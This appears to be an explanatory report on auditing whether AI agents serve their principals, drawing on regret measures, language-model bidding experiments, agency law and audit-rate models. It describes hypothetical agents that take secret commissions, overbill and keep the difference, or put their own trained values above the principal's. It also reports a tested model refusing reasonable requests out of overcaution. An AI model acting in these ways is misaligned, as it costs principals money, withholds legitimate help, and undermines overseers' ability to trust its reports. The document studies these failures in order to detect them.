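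Dube proves that no guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once if one reachable action is better than all the others. If a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving, an honest instruction must yield as much as the best action. No other action yields that much, so the honest instruction must produce the best action, and the guardrail isn't binding.

Dube's main experiment illustrates the trade-off. When the winner pays its own bid, the ideal bid against the rival described above is half the true value, so a good agent bids half of what the principal reports. The guardrail leaves the first $40 of a bid unchanged and cuts anything above that by 60%. The table shows the results for an advertiser with a true value of $200.

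| Reported value | Agent's bid | Bid after the guardrail | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (honest) | $100 | $64 | $29.01 |
| $300 | $150 | $84 | $32.48 |
| $375 | $188 | $99 | $33.33 |
| $500 | $250 | $124 | $31.41 |

This guardrail is binding and practically preserves capability, but under it the advertiser does best by falsely reporting $375, which earns $4.32 more than an honest report would.

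A hard limit of $40 would remove the reason to lie, because no report could produce a higher bid. But the average gain would then be only $21.33, $12 less than the best bid would earn. In general, the principal's loss under a guardrail is the amount that a false report could recover plus the amount that no report could recover.

The designer can also have the agent pick the best action for the principal among those the limit permits. The principal then still does best by being honest, but it is worse off if the limit excludes its ideal action.

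Dube applies this reasoning to the safety layers of language models. If a filter changes an answer but users could still get a better one by rewording the request, they have a reason to do so or to try to get round the filter. But "better" here means better for the user, and many filters exist to protect other people, so a designer may reasonably choose a hard block even if it leaves the user with a worse answer.

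A guardrail can also hurt several principals together even if it seems harmless to each of them. Suppose two agents, each with its own principal, choose between a joint project and a solo job. If both agents choose the joint project, each principal gets 4, but if only one does, that agent's principal gets nothing. An agent that chooses the solo job always gets its principal 3. If the other agent is equally likely to choose either option, the solo job is better on average, so banning the joint project seems harmless. But the ban prevents both principals from getting 4.

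### Results from 25 language models

Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in July 2026. Each model received 25 reported values, from $50 to $650, and the instruction to maximise the client's expected gain. The models weren't told about the guardrail, which Dube applied to their bids afterwards. Dube then calculated within-range regret for five true values between $100 and $300.

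Every model had positive within-range regret. Seventeen of them bid half the reported value every time, up to a ceiling of $300, and so had the same average regret of $5.79, about 15% of what the ideal bids would have earned. For these models, the most profitable report was on average 1.76 times the true value. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest regret, $2.24, but only because its bids were less accurate.

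These results don't reveal much about the models' loyalty, because any agent that bids sensibly in this auction will show the same regret once the guardrail changes its bids. The experiment confirms that the models can solve a simple bidding problem and that the guardrail then creates the predicted reason to lie. Dube acknowledges that the guardrail is artificial and doesn't represent any model's own safety training.

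In another experiment, five of the models could bid only a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. Four of them bid half, so their within-range regret was zero. This is consistent with the theorem, because the ideal bid was permitted and the guardrail wasn't binding. GPT-4o usually bid three-quarters, and its regret was $9.39.

Dube also told the same five models the guardrail's formula. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three miscalculated and had more regret than before. These results show that poor arithmetic can also cause within-range regret, which Dube describes as a measure of misalignment.

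The auction is simple enough that an auditor can try a full range of reports. Written instructions have far too many possibilities to try them all, and Dube proves that calculating the regret exactly can be intractable. An auditor would have to estimate it from a sample of cases, and the estimate would be too low if the search missed the best instruction. The estimate would also apply only to the version of the agent tested. Dube suggests publishing it with a safety margin and repeating the test once updates to the agent could have raised its regret by as much as that margin.

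### What a zero leaves open

An agent that always does the same thing regardless of its instructions has no within-range regret, because a different instruction would not change what it does. Dube points out that such an agent is useless.

A disloyal agent can also have zero within-range regret. The first purchasing agent sent urgent orders to A and ordinary orders to C, which paid the agent a commission. Suppose the company can tell this agent only whether an order is urgent. If the company calls an ordinary order urgent, the order goes to A and earns 1 point instead of 6. If it calls an urgent order ordinary, the order goes to C and earns 2 points instead of 10. The company can't gain by lying, so within-range regret is zero, although swap regret is 1 point per order.

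The result changes if some instruction would make the agent use B. Suppose the agent obeys when the company says it won't deal with C. The company could then gain 2 points on each ordinary order by claiming this, and within-range regret on those orders would be 2.

Within-range regret shows whether a principal could be served better by giving different instructions, while swap regret can detect a loss that no instruction would fix. An ordinary log isn't enough to measure within-range regret, because the measurement requires running the agent on instructions the principal never gave.

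### Testing loyalty without measuring regret

Other tests check an agent's conduct directly. In April 2026 Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini on 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business scenarios. The model's instructions included its duties under a contract, a spending limit and a list of approved vendors. Seven rule-based checks and a second language model scored its responses.

The judging model passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones. All seven failures were refusals of reasonable requests. For example, the tested model refused to estimate the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic because it treated its permission to buy from certain vendors as a limit on everything it could do. The tested model passed the check on asking for confirmation before a purchase in all 47 scenarios, but some involved no purchase.

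The conflict-of-interest check applied to only three scenarios, and the model passed all three. This is very little evidence about how it handles commissions. An earlier version of the check recorded a pass whenever it found no sign of a commission, even if the scenario hadn't tested for one. Greenwood changed these results to "not applicable".

A conduct test can catch things a regret test misses, such as an undisclosed commission that costs the company nothing. But the scorer needs to know the commission exists, and a single conversation can't reveal a small loss repeated over thousands of orders. Greenwood also notes that the test doesn't cover long interactions or attempts to manipulate the agent.

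### Has anyone audited a real agent this way?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a swap-regret audit on a language-model agent's deployment logs to judge its loyalty, though a company could have done so privately. Dube lists as an open problem how to certify that an agent serves its principal rather than the platform that runs it.

The simulated markets in Bichler and colleagues' study would suit this calculation. One of the agents outputs a probability for every price, and a random draw then picks one, so its log can include the probabilities that the pricing audit needs. A researcher who also has the rival's prices can calculate exactly what every other price would have earned. This would test the method on a language model, but a study of loyalty would also need an agent with a known reason to favour someone other than its principal.

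## What does a failed test show, and what should follow from it?

An agent fails a regret test when its log doesn't show that its regret is low enough. Loyal agents can fail too, so how strongly a failure suggests disloyalty depends on how often loyal and disloyal agents fail and how common disloyalty is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are disloyal and 95 of them fail, along with 180 of the 900 loyal ones. Then only 35% of the agents that failed are disloyal. If further checks cleared 150 of the loyal agents that failed and none of the disloyal ones, 76% of the remaining failed agents would be disloyal.

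A loyal agent can fail a regret test because it is still learning, lacks competence, explored too little, or obeyed a limit that the payoff measure omits. The auditor may also have measured the wrong payoff, or evaluated each decision separately when cooperating now brought better treatment later.

### Telling honest failures from disloyal ones

Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller's prices may be poor while it is learning, but expect them to improve. An auditor can check for improvement by tracking how the gain from one replacement, such as B for C, changes over the log. The table shows this gain per order for two agents that each placed 10,000 orders.

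| Orders | Agent still learning | Agent taking a commission from C |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Second 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Third 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Last 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Both agents have the same average regret over the whole log, but only the first agent's regret is falling. The auditor should use the same replacement throughout, because picking the best one in each period would inflate every figure by chance. A fall in regret doesn't prove the agent innocent, since C may have stopped paying.

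An incompetent agent makes mistakes whether or not an outsider gains from them. Suppose an agent makes 200 costly mistakes in choosing among five similar suppliers. If the mistakes were random, each supplier would benefit from about 40, and rarely would any benefit from more than 55. If one benefited from 90, there would have to be some other explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as an out-of-date price list. The auditor can also look at choices in which no outsider has a stake, such as which of the company's own warehouses should store a delivery. If the agent does well on these but badly on similarly difficult choices among suppliers, it is probably not just incompetent.

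If an agent fails because it explored too little, most of its regret total will come from pessimistic assumptions about untried options and from the margin for error. Suppose the limit for passing is 0.10 and the agent's total is 0.15, of which 0.02 is estimated loss, 0.06 comes from untried options and 0.07 is the margin. The auditor has then found little evidence of harm and needs a longer log with more random choices. As the last two parts shrink, a loyal agent's total should fall below the limit, while a disloyal agent's estimated loss should remain.

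The auditor checks legal limits differently, by removing the forbidden options and recalculating regret. The first purchasing agent's swap regret of 1 per order came from sending 50 ordinary orders to C instead of B. Regret would fall to zero if B had no licence to supply any of those goods, but only to 0.8 if B lacked a licence for just ten of the orders. The auditor should also check that the agent applied the rule to every supplier. If it avoided B for lacking a licence but bought from C, which also lacked one, the licence was not its real reason for avoiding B.

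Ethical limits are harder to judge. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where this would break the law. They imagine a shopping agent that finds two sellers of the same phonograph and buys from the more expensive one because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. A human agent who did this would fall short of the duty of loyalty, even if nobody had paid them to do it. On this view, an ethical limit excuses the agent only if the principal shares it or has agreed to it.

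### When the auditor measures the wrong payoff

An auditor can infer what a principal wants from past choices or from written instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* compared the two with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent with those choices still visible. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agents' decisions could determine the participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to write clearly.

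| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions. The AI-written instructions succeeded, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but that people struggle to find the right ones. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, although the instructions it wrote were no better than people's own.

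The advantage of using choices was small. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people chose to rely on the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than chance. An auditor therefore can't determine which source to trust by asking the principal.

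Even the best of these agents would be a rough standard for an audit. An auditor who used its predictions to define the right choice would have marked 26% of people's own later choices as mistakes. But the predictions were 99% accurate on easy questions, and many of the harder questions involved lotteries with similar average payoffs. Measuring the payoff badly in this way is therefore more likely to explain a small regret than a large one.

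The principal's past choices and written instructions sometimes pointed to different decisions. When agents had both and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. An auditor who worked only from past choices could fail an agent for following its principal's instructions. Calculating regret separately against the choices and the instructions is safer, because a failure on both measures is harder to excuse.

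The auditor can also show the principal a sample of disputed decisions without revealing what the agent chose. If the principal mostly picks the same options as the agent, the payoff measure is probably wrong. But people's choices can reflect impatience or a wish to look good, so this check may not show what they really want.

### Who has to prove what

The pricing audit puts the burden of proof on the seller, which fails unless its log shows low regret. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller may fail without having colluded. They defend the rule by arguing that good sellers can meet it. Algorithms with low regret already exist, and an operator can adapt any other good algorithm by adding random choices. If these make up 2.5% of decisions, regret rises only slightly, and the algorithm needs about 2.6% more rounds to make as many decisions of its own.

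A similar argument applies to an agent's operator, which usually controls the log and how much the agent explores. If gaps in the log counted in the operator's favour, the operator would have a reason to leave them. But this argument assumes that a good agent can pass the test. Adding random choices may do little harm, but the test may still need a log of millions of decisions, and an agent that places 500 orders a year will never produce that many. If such an agent failed, the result would show only that the test was unsuitable for it.

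The burden of proof should also depend on how the principal plans to use the result. A company deciding whether to let an agent keep buying without supervision can reasonably demand proof of low regret. Before accusing the operator of disloyalty, the company should have evidence that regret is high even under the assumptions most favourable to the agent. If the log is not enough to prove either, the agent can keep working under closer supervision while the company gathers more data.

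### A violation in itself or a reason to investigate

American competition law deals with suspect conduct in two ways. Under a *per se rule*, conduct such as price-fixing is itself the violation, and a court doesn't ask what effect it had. Under the *rule of reason*, a court examines the conduct's purpose, its effects and the surrounding market before deciding whether it was unreasonable. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* traces the rule of reason to a 1911 Supreme Court case about Standard Oil, and notes that courts have since narrowed the range of per se rules.

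The paper presents its audit as a per se rule, under which a seller would violate the law simply by failing the audit. The economist Joseph Harrington had already proposed another per se rule, which would prohibit certain pricing algorithms that support prices above the competitive level. His reason is that a court can in principle read a program's code, which it can't do with a person's mind.

Per se rules are simple to apply, but they can forbid harmless or useful conduct. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* criticises San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting for covering even programs that would increase competition. The paper's own rule would also catch sellers that are merely bad at setting prices, which the paper accepts because a profit-seeking seller is unlikely to have a good business reason for using an algorithm that doesn't optimise. When the regulator doesn't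 know a seller's true cost, the paper recommends using the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable.

The rule of reason suits an accusation of disloyalty better. Unlike the seller in this argument, an agent can have good reasons to give up some measured payoff, such as a legal limit, a wish the principal never wrote down or a relationship worth preserving. The right response also depends on the cause. A company might retrain or replace an incompetent agent, collect more data on one that explored too little and take legal action if one was bribed. Treating every failure as a betrayal would lead to the wrong response in most of these cases.

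An inquiry could let the operator invent an excuse for every bad decision. The principal can limit this by writing down the payoff measure and any permitted exceptions before the agent starts work, and by requiring the operator to prove that an exception applied.

A per se rule still makes sense for promises that don't depend on motive. A contract could require an agent that fails on routine orders to get approval for them in future, or require its operator to refund the estimated loss. It could treat a missing or altered log the same way. The company then gets a quick remedy without proving that anyone was disloyal.

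### Breaches that cause no regret

Riedl and Desai explain that the loyalty rules in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, require everything an agent does in that role to be for the principal's benefit. The agent may not use the position to gain material benefits for itself. In one of their examples, a principal is willing to spend $10,000 on 100 widgets. The agent buys them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. If every other supplier charges more than $10,000, a log based on the agent's bills will show no regret, because the $9,000 price never appears in it.

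An agent can breach its duty of loyalty without harming the principal. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks using information acquired while representing a client, which is a breach even if the client is unharmed. They would apply the same principle to a company whose shopping agent collects competitive intelligence from its users' purchases.

Low regret isn't enough to satisfy the duty of loyalty, which concerns conflicts of interest as well as results. An auditor has to look for conflicts in payment records, contracts with sellers and the standing instructions the operator gave the agent. Riedl and Desai point out that language models generally prioritize a platform's instructions over the user's, and that the platform can keep its instructions secret. A failed regret test can give the principal grounds to demand these records and an estimate of the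 loss, but high regret alone doesn't show that a conflict existed.

It is also unclear who owes this duty when the agent is a program. Software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment, so Genasci Smith and colleagues want the duty to fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They doubt courts would impose it under existing common law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly, and they call for legislation or regulation.

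The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would prohibit behaviour that benefits an agent's provider "to the detriment of the user". This wording seems to make harm part of the violation, so evidence of regret could matter more than it does in the lawyer's case. Each user's loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit, but a regulator could combine the logs of thousands of users.

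### Correcting choices before they cause a loss

Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose preventing high regret instead of punishing it. Sellers would enclose each pricing algorithm in a "pricing wrapper", a second program that receives the algorithm's recommended price and sets the price charged. The wrapper experiments and, for each price it uses, tracks what another fixed price would have earned on those occasions and what following the recommendation would have earned. Known learning methods can make the regret from both comparisons vanish in the long run, even though the wrapper observes only the results of the prices it charges.

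In the purchasing agent's case, the wrapper would stop using C, because B is better for both kinds of order. In the long run, the company would earn at least the 800 points per 100 orders that the agent's recommendations would have brought. The wrapper, like the auditor, wouldn't need data on which orders were urgent.

Hartline and colleagues' exploration wrapper only adds random choices so that an auditor can test the agent. Chassang and Ortner's wrapper also overrides the agent's choice when it finds a better one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* classifies a requirement to use Chassang and Ortner's wrapper as a per se rule, because the requirement would prohibit any pricing algorithm without such a wrapper.

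The wrapper can protect the principal even if nobody finds out why the agent recommends C. But its guarantee holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long this would take in realistic markets. The wrapper also accounts only for immediate payoffs, so it could ruin a relationship that depends on cooperation. It would also hide disloyalty if the principal looked only at the results. The principal should therefore keep a record of the wrapper's corrections, since an agent that needs correcting mainly when it recommends C deserves investigation.

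### How often to check and what penalties to set

Calculating regret is easy once a good log exists, but investigating a failure can take a lot of work. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how to ration such checks. Their model concerns people who may lie to get a larger payment, such as applicants for benefits or tax relief. The authority announces how often it will check each type of claim. The applicants then choose whichever self-interested response is worst for the authority.

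If a false claim brings a payment of $y$, an honest one brings $x$, and the penalty for lying is $F$, lying doesn't pay when the chance $p$ of a check satisfies

$$p>\frac{y-x}{F}$$

In their example, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. Checking slightly more than a quarter of the higher claims makes everyone honest, and the authority's payoff is then about 1.9 per applicant. The payoff is 0.25 when it checks exactly a quarter, because applicants entitled to 1 are then indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and may all lie. An authority that can check no more than a quarter of all applicants can't rule out everyone claiming 2.

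Doubling the penalty would halve the required rate of checks. Higher penalties and cheaper checks never leave the authority worse off in this model. The authority gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the claims if there are many small applicants and penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. In some simulations, the best policy allows some lying because stopping it would cost more than it would save.

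A principal could use the same reasoning to decide how often to seek independent quotes or inspect an operator's payment records. It should check most often where an outsider could offer the largest commission relative to the penalty. However, Das and colleagues assume that a check always reveals the truth and leave imperfect checks to future work.

Imperfect checks are easy to add in a simple case. Suppose an operator can gain $g$ from disloyalty, and a check catches disloyal operators with probability $d$ but wrongly condemns loyal ones with probability $f$. Disloyalty then doesn't pay if

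$$p>\frac{g}{(d-f)\,F}$$

Suppose an operator gains $10,000 per quarter from disloyalty and the penalty is $100,000. If a check has an 80% chance of catching a disloyal operator and a 5% chance of condemning a loyal one, the company has to check about 13% of operators each quarter. A loyal operator then loses about $670 per quarter on average to mistaken penalties. Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks but leaves this average unchanged, because mistaken penalties become half as common and twice as large. If the company didn't rule out innocent explanations and wrongly condemned 20% of the loyal operators it checked, it would have to check about 17% of operators, and a loyal one would lose about $3,300 per quarter on average.
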